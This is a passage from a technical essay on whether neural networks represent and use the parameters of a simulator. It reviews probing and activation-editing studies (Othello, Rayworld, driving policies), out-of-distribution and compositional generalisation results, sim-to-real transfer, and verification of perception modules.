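A braking network can hold a pedestrian's distance in a form that any linear probe reads perfectly, and still ignore it. Suppose one layer has two units:

a = 1 if a pedestrian stands within 20 metres, otherwise 0,

b = the pedestrian's distance in metres.

Suppose a layer stores the distance in b and a value computed from the distance in a. If the later layers brake whenever a is 1 and give b a weight of zero, a probe recovers the distance with an R² of 1, but changing b never changes the decision. Real networks probably contain many such unused values. An earlier layer may use the distance to compute a, and skip connections then carry the distance forward to layers that don't use it.

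An intervention can show whether a network uses a parameter, but a change in the output isn't enough, because random damage to the activations would also change it. A simulator supplies the output that a correct edit should produce. Suppose a researcher edits the activations for a scene so that they encode the same scene with the pedestrian moved from 60 metres to 12. A braking model should then make the correct decision for the new scene. A model that predicts the next frame of a video should produce the frame that the simulator renders after moving the edited scene forward by one step.

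### Causal abstraction

The formal version of this test is causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. The researcher writes a small causal model of the task and checks whether interventions on the network's activations have the same effects as interventions on the small model's variables. The intervention on the network usually copies activations from its run on one input into its run on another.

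For example, the small model might have two variables, distance and weather, and brake if the pedestrian is closer than 20 metres on a dry road or 40 metres in rain. In scene A the pedestrian is 60 metres away in rain, and in scene B 30 metres away on a dry road. Neither scene calls for braking, but the small model brakes if it is given the distance from B and the weather from A. To test the network, researchers copy only the activations that supposedly hold the distance from its run on B into its run on A. If the network brakes too, the copied activations can't have carried a finished decision, since the decision in both scenes was not to brake. Distributed alignment search learns which directions in the activations to copy so that such swaps succeed as often as possible.

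A successful swap is weaker evidence when the researcher has more freedom to choose how activations map to variables. Suppose a layer only copies the pixels. A flexible enough procedure could work out the whole scene from that layer, change the distance, draw the new picture and write it back. Every swap would then succeed in any accurate network, although the layer contains only an image. The researcher would be attributing to the network a computation that the procedure performed. Restricting the mapping to a few linear directions reduces this risk, but then a failed swap may only mean that the network stores the variable in some other form. The test also gives no guarantee about swaps that nobody has tried.

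### The board inside an Othello model

The best-known interventions of this kind use the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must enclose at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games. The model received only lists of moves and learned to predict the next one. The state of the board corresponds to the simulator's hidden parameters, because it determines which moves are legal but the model never sees it.

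The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. When Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with one particular opening move, the rate was still 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games. Linear probes that predicted whether each square was black, white or empty had error rates above 20% at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

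They then edited single squares by adjusting a middle layer's activations with gradient descent until the probe classified the disc there as the opposite colour. They repeated this at every later layer, because those layers otherwise bring back information from the unedited ones. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so the model must have been applying something like the rules to the edited position.

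Li and colleagues concluded that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes had done poorly on the same model because of how the discs were labelled. When the labels were whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), linear probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white.

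The reason is a small piece of arithmetic. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is

c = p × m.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of p and m gives their product. Over a whole game, m matches c about half the time, so it doesn't help a linear probe predict colour. The 75% is roughly what one would expect from a probe that can tell which squares are empty and guesses the colours of the rest. Slightly more than half of the squares are occupied on average, so such a probe would be right about 73% of the time. The labels "mine" and "yours" make the model's task simpler because the rule for a legal move is then the same on every turn, while black and white would require a separate version of the rule for each player.

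The new labels also made editing simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations without gradient descent. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc in the same way reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

However, the model could also find moves without the decoded board. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked in this phase, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to combine several methods. Nanda and colleagues also found that editing too few layers had little effect, perhaps because the unedited layers keep traces of the old board or because later layers undo the change. A failed edit is therefore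 weak evidence that a model doesn't use a parameter.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the probing to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found the board layout in all of them.

### Rayworld: two discs seen through rays

An Othello board has discrete squares and exact rules, whereas a street scene has continuous positions that the model must infer from images. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) therefore compared the game with an environment closer to video. They used the same transformer throughout, with eight blocks and about 25 million parameters, and changed little except the training data.

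In Rayworld, two discs move at constant velocity across a flat, trapezoidal field in front of an observer. The simulator's state is eight numbers, the position and velocity of each disc. The simulator draws each frame as a row of 128 pixels by casting 128 rays from the observer. A pixel is 0.4 or 0.8, depending on which disc its ray hits first, or 0 if the ray hits neither. Frames show distance only indirectly, because a farther disc covers fewer rays and the nearer disc can hide the other. The model learns to predict the next frame from the earlier ones. In one variant the discs disappear for up to 12 frames at a time, and others use fewer rays and larger discs.

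They also simplified Othello in two ways. One change lets players place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, without enclosing anything. The other removes flipping, so a disc never changes colour.

An edit moves one disc in Rayworld to a random free spot or flips one disc in Othello. Brodjian and colleagues tried three ways of writing the new state s* into the activations z.

- **Linear probe.** If the probe reads the state as Wz + b, the edit is z* = z + αW⁺(s* − Wz − b), where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. With α = 1, this is the smallest change after which the probe reads exactly s*.
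- **Nonlinear probe.** The edit takes 100 gradient steps that bring the reading of a small network closer to s*, and repeats this at later layers.
- **Inverse map.** A small network m learns to predict the activations from the simulator's state. The edit replaces the activations at one layer with m(s*).

They fitted all three on ordinary runs of the model, without showing them any output that an edit should produce. Their main score, the edit index, looks only at the rays or squares that the edit should change:

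edit index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new),

where d_new is the distance from the model's prediction to the correct output for the edited world, and d_old the distance to the output for the unedited one. If a ray should change from 0 to 0.8 and the model predicts 0.6, then d_old is 0.6, d_new is 0.2 and the index is +0.5. An edit that has no effect on a perfect model scores −1. An edit counts as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and it also reduces the error over the whole output by at least a quarter.

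The table gives the edit index for each environment, and an asterisk marks success. The decoding column gives R² for continuous positions. For the Othello board and positions sorted into bins, it gives the fraction by which the probe reduces errors compared with always guessing the most common answer.

| Environment | Linear decoding | Linear-probe edit | Nonlinear-probe edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
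| Othello, standard | 0.98 | +0.82* | +0.83* | +0.81* |
| Othello, easier placement | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66* |
| Othello, easier placement, no flipping | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, no flipping | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, standard | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59* |
| Rayworld, disappearing discs | 0.91 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51* |
| Rayworld, 128 rays, large discs | 0.91 | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.57* |
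| Rayworld, 16 rays | 0.89 | +0.16 | −0.10 | +0.66* |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.89 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71* |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.85 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81* |
| 128 rays, 3,736 position bins | 0.26 | −0.31 | +0.31 | +0.64* |
| 16 rays, 77 bins | 0.88 | −0.06 | +0.28 | +0.82* |
| 8 rays, 30 bins | 0.94 | +0.38 | +0.46* | +0.87* |
| 5 rays, 14 bins | 0.93 | +0.51* | +0.60* | +0.91* |

Decoding accuracy barely predicts which edits work. Probes were perfect in the Othello variant with standard placement and no flipping, but every edit failed. Every game of this variant fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe can therefore read the colour even from an untrained network, and the training games contain no examples of what would happen if a disc had the other colour.

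In the version of the game with easier placement and no flipping, legal moves do depend on colour, but the edits still failed. The inverse map reached +0.86 only when the researchers fitted it to a single point in the game, after 20 moves. That map also worked two moves earlier or later, but not one move earlier or later, when it was the other player's turn. The model evidently uses colour in this game, but in a form that a single map for all turns doesn't capture.

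### Why a readable position can resist editing

In Rayworld, the linear-probe edit with α = 1 changed the probe's output to the disc's new position, as intended, but the disc in the predicted frame stayed where it was.

A toy layer shows how this can happen. Let it have eight units, where unit i holds the brightness of ray i, and let a disc of brightness 1 cover a single ray. A linear probe can read the disc's position perfectly as

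position = 1h₁ + 2h₂ + … + 8h₈.

If the disc is at ray 2, h₂ is 1 and the other units are 0. The smallest change that moves the probe's output from 2 to 6 adds 4i/204 to each unit i, because 1² + 2² + … + 8² = 204. Unit 2 then holds 1.04, unit 6 holds 0.12 and unit 8 holds 0.16. The probe's output is now 6, but the layer still represents a bright disc at ray 2, with faint activity at the other rays. Moving the disc to ray 6 would switch unit 2 off and unit 6 on. An inverse map produces this pattern because it has learned the whole layer's activations for a disc at ray 6.

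The toy layer also suggests why bins help. A probe for "there is a disc at ray 6" puts its weight on unit 6, which the edit has to change. In Rayworld with eight rays, the nonlinear-probe edit scored −0.07 with continuous positions and +0.46 with bins that group positions by the rays a disc covers. Evenly spaced bins also helped, but less.

Brodjian and colleagues found signs that the real network works in a similar way. They passed the activations after each block directly through the output layer and saw a rough version of the next frame after block 3 and most of the detail after block 5. The inverse map also improved over these blocks, from −0.23 at the input to +0.59 after block 6. They hypothesize that the network shifts its recent frames and gradually refines a picture of the next one, without computing the discs' two-dimensional positions. A probe can still read the positions because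 the picture largely determines them.

In the standard Othello model, by contrast, the inverse map succeeded only after blocks 4 and 5. Preventing blocks 7 and 8 from attending to earlier moves barely worsened the model's predictions. The model seems to compute the board state by the middle of the network and then use it to determine the legal moves.

Tests did not support several other explanations for the failure in Rayworld. Giving the model Othello's input and output format, with whole frames as symbols, changed little. Replacing the probe's direction with the average direction in which the activations move as a disc moves also changed little. With five observers around the field, linear decoding reached 0.98, but the linear-probe edit scored only +0.02.

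A researcher can use the inverse map to control the model through the simulator's parameters even if the model never computes with them. In standard Rayworld, the map predicted only about a third of the variance in the activations at the layer where it edited best, so much of that variance must matter little for the next frame. The map had not just memorised examples, because it did better than copying the average activations of the ten most similar training scenes, which scored +0.33. But a network of the same size, trained to draw frames directly from the simulator's state, scored +0.61 on its own output, so the map could be doing much of the drawing itself. A flexible link leaves this loophole open in causal abstraction.

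The effect of an edit is also brief. In a test on 32 cases, an edit scored +0.61 on the first predicted frame and −0.63 on the next, because the model processes its earlier frames again and they still show the disc on its old path. The effect lasted only when the researchers rewrote those frames as well.

### When prediction favours the simulator's variables

To explain why the Othello model forms a board and the Rayworld model apparently forms no map of positions, Brodjian and colleagues turn to computational mechanics, a theory of prediction. Take two histories of observations, x and x′. They belong to the same causal state if

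P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every u,

where u stands for future inputs that come from outside, such as the direction in which the camera will point. In Othello, two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, belong to the same causal state. The causal state is the least that a model must keep in order to predict as well as possible.

The simulator's state always contains enough information to predict future observations, because it generates them. The causal state is at most as detailed, so prediction pushes a model to represent a parameter only if different values lead to different expected futures. In standard Othello, changing a disc's colour usually changes which moves are legal now or later. Without flipping and with standard placement, colour adds no information beyond the disc's square, so the causal state leaves it out. For Rayworld,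 Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a model with one fixed viewpoint needs to keep only what will be visible from there.

The theory implies that increasing the number of possible future inputs would change this. Two histories count as the same only if they lead to the same predictions for every possible input, so adding inputs moves the causal state closer to the simulator's state. The researchers rendered each frame from a different viewpoint and withheld the next viewpoint until the model had processed the current frame. In one version, the model had to draw the next frame from a single state stored before it knew the viewpoint. In the other, it could look back over the whole history once it knew the viewpoint.

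| Training | Linear-probe edit | Nonlinear-probe edit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 rays, fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| 8 rays, viewpoint withheld, whole history available | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| 8 rays, viewpoint withheld, one stored state | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| 128 rays, fixed viewpoint | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 128 rays, viewpoint withheld, one stored state | +0.20 | +0.14 |

Both kinds of probe could now edit continuous positions with eight rays, but with 128 rays the scores rose without reaching the threshold for success. The gain disappeared when the model could reread its history. The theory predicts this, because the model then doesn't need a stored state that works for every viewpoint.

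The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the unknown viewpoint and how much from having to pass everything through one stored state. Separating the two would require a third version with a single stored state and a known viewpoint. The five-observer result also suggests that causal states are only part of the explanation. Five views nearly determine where both discs are, so the causal state must contain fairly precise positions, but probe edits failed there too. The theory specifies which distinctions a model must keep but not how the model represents them, and whether editing along a probe's direction works depends on that representation. The practical suggestion is still useful to developers because a simulator can easily redraw any scene from a new camera position.

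### Removing position from a video generator

Taking a parameter out of a representation is easier than writing in a new value, and it gives a simpler test of use. Jain and Wu, whose probes read objects' positions from the video generator Wan 2.2, fitted a linear predictor of position, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated the process until new predictors found almost nothing. If the columns of B are these directions, at right angles and of length 1, the edited activations are

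h̃ = h − BBᵀh.

Removing the position directions took out an average of 34 of the 3,072 dimensions. It raised the generator's training loss, which measures how well the generator turns a noisy video back into a clean one, by 0.602. Removing the same number of random directions raised the loss by 0.012. Removing high-variance directions, scaled so that the total variance lost was the same, raised it by 0.023. Removing the position directions raised the loss more than either control in each of the 100 clips examined, though these clips came from the same collection that Jain and Wu had used to find the directions.

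The generator depends on these directions, but possibly for more than the positions of objects. Jain and Wu found the directions from patches that objects covered, but removed them from every patch in the video. Some of the directions may encode where a patch lies in the frame, which the generator would also need for drawing the background. A higher loss also doesn't show that objects ended up in the wrong place. The evidence would be much stronger if editing the activations to move an apple half a metre to the left moved it that far in the generated video.

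### Correcting a driving policy's predictions

Jeon and colleagues came closer to such a test. They studied a driving policy that imitates recorded drivers, another trained by trial and error in a simulator, and SMART, a model that predicts the movements of several vehicles at once. They divided the area around the car into an 8 by 8 grid of cells 12.5 metres wide and used probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

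These probes were weak for the imitating policy. Their F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect probe, stayed below 0.1, though a probe on the raw input scored even lower. Probes for the car's own future position scored above 0.5. Before collisions, the probe's signal for the area close to the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash. The policy trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely to provide much evidence.

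Jeon and colleagues also edited the simulator's scenes instead of the activations. When they removed all the other vehicles, the policies left the road more often and made less progress, although driving should have become easier. So the policies use information about other vehicles, but partly in ways unrelated to avoiding them. The policies may have driven worse because the recorded data contains few empty roads.

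In the main intervention, the researchers added a probe's direction for a chosen future position to the activations for one nearby vehicle. They then used a second probe to read the car's own plan from a later layer. In some scenes, the chosen position put the other vehicle in the car's path, and the researchers checked whether the plan changed suitably. In others, it corrected a wrong prediction, and they checked whether the plan improved.

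| Policy | Plan adapted to a changed prediction | Plan improved after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| trial and error | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The type of manoeuvre also mattered. The imitating policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 where it should have.

These results suggest that predictions about other vehicles influence the plan, at least in many scenes. However, there were few corrections, and the researchers selected and labelled the scenes themselves. They also read the plan from a probe and did not let the car drive on after the edit, so a "safer plan" here means only that the probe's output was safer. The change in that output could overstate the effect if the policy's steering relies on other activations.

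All three models receive vehicle coordinates and road data instead of camera images, so the study tests prediction and the use of decoded parameters, not perception. Theodoridis and colleagues did start from images, and their edit made a vision-language model describe a road without its pedestrian. But the edit changed only whether a pedestrian was present, and the model produced a description instead of a driving decision.

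## Does recovery hold in unfamiliar scenes and on real images?

A model may recover and use a pedestrian's distance in every scene that resembles its training scenes but still get it wrong elsewhere. Suppose a simulator's training scenes contain adults by day and night, children only by day, and nobody more than 35 metres away. A child at night is a new combination of familiar values. An adult at 50 metres is beyond the range of distances in training. A photograph of a real adult 20 metres away at noon has familiar values, but the simulator did not produce the image.

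Good training results don't show whether recovery holds in any of these cases. A perception module that returns the true distance Z and one that returns the smaller of Z and 35 metres agree on every training scene, so they have the same training loss. But for the adult at 50 metres, the second module is wrong by 15 metres. Only experiments can show which module a trained network resembles.

### Networks trained to output the parameters

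Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 models to recover the parameters behind an image, the same task as the perception module in *CAMUS*. Of the 17 methods they used, 13 learn the parameters directly from labels. The other four first learn a representation with little or no labelling, and a small network then predicts the parameters from it.

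The images came from four collections: dSprites (flat white shapes), Shapes3D (a coloured object in a coloured room), CelebGlow (generated faces with adjustable smile, age and hair colour) and MPI3D (photographs of an object on a robot arm). The researchers used about 30% of each collection for training. The table shows a plain convolutional network's R² on the remaining images for each way of choosing the training images.

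| Collection | Random choice | New combinations | Values between training values | Values beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, rotations below 90° | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Shapes3D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| CelebGlow | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| MPI3D | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

(With all rotations allowed, the network scored only 0.82 on a random choice of dSprites images, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.)

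The MPI3D test of new combinations is demanding because the training images never show the arm with both joints turned far from the start. Each of the arm's two joints has 40 positions. The training images include every position of each joint many times, but at least one joint is always in one of its first six positions. The test images cover the other 1,156 of the 1,600 pairs of positions.

The other two MPI3D tests are partly unfair because they also withheld one of the six object colours and one of the three background colours, and these colours have no natural order. If olive is colour number 5 and never appears in training, no network can work out its number from a picture. This objection doesn't apply to the test of new combinations, which withheld no colours.

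Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot in the image. In MPI3D, the network first has to find the arm. A street is more like MPI3D, since pedestrians can appear almost anywhere.

When a parameter lies beyond the training range, the networks mostly predict a value that is closer to the training average than the true value is. For example, if the training average is 20 metres, a network might estimate that a pedestrian 50 metres away is only 32 metres away. Different networks also make similar mistakes. On three of the four collections, their predictions for such parameters correlated with each other at 0.57 or more, but correlated negatively with the true values. So agreement between several networks would be poor evidence that they had located a distant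 pedestrian correctly.

When only one parameter was outside the training values, however, predictions of the others stayed close to their usual accuracy but varied more. For example, a network that misjudges the distance of a pedestrian at 50 metres may still predict the weather correctly. The exceptions are parameters that change how everything else looks. In MPI3D, an unfamiliar camera height was especially harmful because it shifts every object in the image.

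Recovery also failed without labels. SlowVAE, a method with an identifiability proof, learns from unlabelled image pairs. Its R² on MPI3D fell from 0.89 on randomly chosen test images to below zero in all three harder tests. Schott and colleagues point out that such proofs apply only to the distribution of the training data. The small network that reads out the parameters scored at least 0.99 in every test when given the true parameters as input, so it did not cause the drop. Pretraining on a large collection of photographs raised a ResNet-50's MPI3D score from 0.22 to 0.54 on parameter values outside the training range, but its score on new combinations of values went from 0.26 to 0.24.

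### When new combinations work

Later experiments confirm that new combinations are difficult. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), standard networks were mostly perfect on familiar combinations in I-RAVEN, a set of images based on visual puzzles, but never exceeded 70% on new ones. Shapes3D was again much easier.

More images of the same combinations do not help much. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to report two properties, such as shape and colour, and controlled how many of the possible pairs appeared in training. Adding images without adding pairs failed to improve accuracy on unseen pairs. Adding more values and more pairs did improve it, and with enough variety the networks developed a representation in which the two properties add up:

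h(colour i, shape j) = aᵢ + bⱼ.

This form makes new combinations predictable. If training includes a red square, a blue square and a blue circle, the representation of a red circle has to be

h(red, circle) = h(red, square) + h(blue, circle) − h(blue, square).

Uselis and colleagues prove that when a representation has this form, training on two combinations per value is enough for perfect accuracy on all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 pairs.

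Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove the converse in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. Under strict conditions, a network that handles new combinations must have such a representation. The conditions are that a linear readout classifies every combination correctly after training on any permitted subset, and gives the same probabilities whichever subset it learned from. One permitted kind of subset contains a single starting combination and one variant for each property, which for ten yes-or-no properties is 11 of 1,024 combinations. Under these conditions, the representation must be a sum of separate parts, and the directions in which different properties vary must be at right angles.

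The right angles keep one property from affecting the readout of another. A linear probe with weights w computes w·aᵢ + w·bⱼ. If w is at right angles to every difference between the b's, the second term is constant, so the reading for a given colour is the same whatever the shape.

No real network meets the condition of identical probabilities exactly, and the authors call it an idealisation. They found that CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of large vision models, only partly have the additive structure, and that models with more of it do better on unseen combinations. The result is encouraging for someone with a simulator, because a simulator can put a child into a night scene as easily as an adult.

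### Video generators outside the training range

The same contrast appears when a model predicts motion. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on a two-dimensional physics simulator. In the simplest task, a ball moves at constant speed. The generator receives three frames, enough to determine the speed, and produces the rest. The researchers then measured the ball's speed in the generated video.

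For speeds and sizes within the training range, the average error was 0.012 with 3 million training videos, and the measuring method alone accounts for about 0.010 of that. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. Adding training videos did not fix this. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

As in the study by Schott and colleagues, the errors shifted predictions towards the training data. In one experiment, the training speeds were 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. Given a ball at a speed between these ranges, the generator tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled a training video. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the generator mostly predicted the motion correctly. For collisions between two balls, it also handled unseen pairs of speeds inside the region enclosed by the training pairs, but not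 pairs outside it.

In another experiment, the training videos contained fast balls moving in both directions. Given a slow ball moving right, the generator sometimes made it turn round and move left. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model imitates the most similar training case rather than applying a general rule. Similarity depended most on colour, then on size, speed and shape. Given a red square, a generator trained only on videos of red balls and blue squares turned it into a ball in later frames.

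Results were much better for new combinations of object types. In a second simulator, each scene combined four of eight types, which gives 70 possible selections. The researchers kept ten of these for testing, and human judges marked generated videos as abnormal if they broke physical laws.

| Selections in training | Abnormal videos, familiar selections | Abnormal videos, new selections |
|---|---|---|
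| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The total number of videos grew from 600,000 to 6 million as the number of selections increased, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. But the score on familiar selections hardly changed, which suggests that the models already had enough examples of each.

These tests examine what the generators produce, not what a probe could read from them. The largest model had only 456 million parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger generators with more varied training. The survey *World Models* (2026) nevertheless concludes that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce physical laws.

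### One robot arm, three kinds of image

When a model trained in simulation fails on a photograph, it is usually hard to say why, because the photograph differs from the simulated images in both content and appearance. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built the MPI3D dataset to separate these two differences. They took 1,036,800 photographs of a robot arm in a closed, evenly lit box, covering every combination of seven parameters: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and the positions of the two joints. They then rendered the same combinations twice, once in a simplified style and once so realistically that people can hardly tell the images from photographs.

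Researchers trained 270 models with six methods that try, without labels, to give each parameter its own output. Every method worked considerably better when the training and test images were of the same kind, and transfer from either kind of rendering to photographs was poor. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports results for a newer method, DEAR, using the realistic renderings. Its score measures how well single outputs track single parameters, with a maximum of 1. DEAR scored 0.95 when trained and tested on renderings, 0.96 when trained and tested on photographs, and 0.49 when trained on renderings and tested on photographs.

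These scores measure whether a model isolates each parameter, so a probe might still recover the parameters from the photographs. But the scores fell by half even though the scenes matched in all seven parameters and the images looked nearly identical to people. Photographs are not harder in themselves, since Schott and colleagues found similar drops when they repeated their tests on the simplified renderings. They attribute these drops to the three-dimensional scene, in which parts of objects are hidden. The additional loss in MPI3D comes from changing the kind of image between training and testing.

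Simulation was more useful for choosing a method. When tested on photographs, the model settings that did best on realistic renderings beat randomly chosen settings 72% of the time. The settings that did best on simplified renderings beat random ones 78% of the time, so greater realism brought no advantage here.

### From CARLA to real streets

Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation*, trained networks in the CARLA simulator and tested them on nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real cars. The network uses six camera images to mark on a map the areas around the car that other vehicles occupy. The score is the overlap between the marked and true regions, as a percentage of the total area they cover. The researchers matched the simulated cameras and number of vehicles to the real recordings, but a network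 trained only on CARLA still scored just 9.8%.

They improved this in two steps. First they placed the simulated vehicles mostly in a band ahead of and behind the car, regardless of the road layout, which brought the positions closer to those in real traffic. This alone raised the score only to 10.3%. Then they added unlabeled real images to the training. A second network is trained to classify images as real or simulated from the main network's representation, while the main network is trained to prevent this. The main network also trains on its own most confident predictions for real images. The score rose to 17.8%, so most of the gain came from access to real images.

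With this extra training, vehicle placement mattered more than weather. Networks trained only on sunny scenes with the better placement outperformed networks trained on any variety of weather with vehicles placed according to the road layout.

The method rests on a bound for yes-or-no decisions:

real error ≤ simulated error + D + λ.

D measures how differently the simulated and real images affect models of the chosen type, and λ is the smallest total error a single such model could have on both. Even proving that a model makes no mistakes in the simulator would reduce only the first term to zero.

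Making simulated and real images indistinguishable to the network can also cause errors. Suppose half of the simulated images contain a pedestrian, but only a tenth of the real ones do. If the network's representations have the same distribution for both sets, it predicts a pedestrian equally often in each, so its error rates on the two sets add up to at least 40 percentage points. Acuna and colleagues cite a general theorem of this kind as the reason for matching the placement of objects before training.

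There is little evidence about pedestrians. The network's task was to find vehicles, and it sometimes marked pedestrians as vehicles. The researchers suspect that it learned to associate legs with bicycles. Theodoridis and colleagues' pedestrian probes mostly carried over from CARLA to real photographs, but the underlying models were not trained on CARLA.

### Marks that only the renderer leaves

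A model can also fail on real streets because it relies on a flaw in how the simulator draws images. Suppose the simulator draws the street first and then adds the pedestrians, whose outlines come out slightly sharper than everything else in every simulated image. A network can use these sharp outlines to count the pedestrians and to estimate each one's distance from the outline's height and the position of its lowest point.

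Such a network could pass every test inside the simulator. It would find the child at night and the adult at 50 metres, because the simulator sharpens their outlines too. Probes would read the right positions, and editing those positions would change the braking decision correctly. The network could also satisfy the requirement p(g(s)) = s. But it would find no pedestrians in a real photograph, because they don't have these sharpened outlines.

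Choosing the settings independently solves the zebra crossing problem but not this one, because the function g gives every pedestrian a sharp outline, whatever the choice of s.

The developer has to change how the images are rendered instead, for example by blurring and sharpening random parts of them or by adding scenes from a second simulator with different flaws. To test whether the model relies on sharp outlines, the developer can sharpen the outline of a litter bin in a simulated image. If the model then detects a pedestrian, it is relying on the outline.

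### The two conditions in *CAMUS*

Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that simulated training images must look realistic and cover a wide enough range of situations for a model to generalise correctly. If the images don't look realistic, the network might overfit the simulator's simplified drawing.

Realism in this sense is not enough, as the MPI3D renderings show. The condition should concern the features the network uses, which can include differences that people overlook. Realism may not be strictly necessary either. Acuna and colleagues describe domain randomisation, in which developers deliberately vary a simulator in unrealistic ways. If pedestrians appear in green, striped and blurred versions, colour and texture stop being reliable clues, so the network is more likely to use shape. Acuna and colleagues also found that their extra training made up for much of the performance lost when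 they switched off CARLA's realistic camera effects.

The condition on coverage has better support but needs to be more specific. It is not enough to cover every value of every parameter, since the MPI3D training images did that and the networks still failed on new pairs of joint positions. Covering every combination is impossible, because ten parameters with ten values each have ten billion combinations. In practice, the condition could mean extending each range beyond what the car will meet, leaving no wide gaps, and varying the parameters independently, so that most new scenes lie between familiar ones. This may conflict with matching real traffic, where children at night are rare, but a developer could include many such scenes in training and then correct for their frequency.

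### Recovery without a parameter list

For a simulated image, recovery means that the model's estimates match the settings that produced the image. A real photograph has no such settings to compare against. Some simulator parameters, such as the number of the 3D figure used for a pedestrian, have no real-world counterpart. Others, such as a fog density of 0.4, must first be converted into something measurable, such as visibility distance.

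The remaining, shorter list contains only parameters that make sense in both the simulator and the real world, such as how many pedestrians there are and where they stand. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose such a shared list for comparing several simulators, and the same list could cover a real street. In MPI3D, the true values are known because the robot moves the arm to known positions. On a street, people have to mark the pedestrians, or a laser scanner has to measure their distances.

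These substitutes contain errors of their own. Suppose the measured distances are off by 0.5 metres on average (as a root mean square), and the model's estimates differ from them by 0.6 metres. If the two errors are unrelated, their squares add up, so the model's own error is

√(0.6² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.33 metres.

A guarantee must allow for the largest possible measurement error. If a measurement may be off by 0.2 metres, the model's estimate must be within 0.3 metres of it to show that the estimate is within 0.5 metres of the truth. This check also covers only photographs for which someone has taken measurements.

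Human labels are least reliable for the objects that are hardest to perceive. Acuna and colleagues note that people may be unable to label distant or hidden objects, whereas a simulator labels even fully hidden ones. If an annotator misses a pedestrian at 60 metres, a model that detects the pedestrian scores worse than one that does not.

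## Can recovery be proved for every scene a simulator can generate?

Unlike real photographs, simulated images come with known settings, so a developer can aim to prove that a model recovers those settings for every scene the simulator can generate. Testing covers only a sample of scenes, and a model that passes on a million of them may still fail on the next.

In *CAMUS*, the statement to prove is that p(g(s)) lies within ε of s for every s in S. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, receives the opposite request:

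find s in S such that ‖s − p(g(s))‖ > ε.

If the solver finds such a setting, the developer has a scene in which perception fails and can add it to the training data. If the solver proves that no such setting exists, the requirement holds for all of S, including scenes that nobody has rendered. The solver may also run out of time before it establishes either result.

A solver can check a huge or infinite number of settings by grouping them into cases instead of testing scenes one at a time. A common type of network unit outputs either 0 or a weighted sum of its inputs. Once the solver fixes which of the two each unit outputs, the whole network becomes one linear formula, which is easy to check over a range of inputs. But 30 such units have up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations, so the solver has to rule out most of them without examining each one.

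### The obstacle experiment in *CAMUS*

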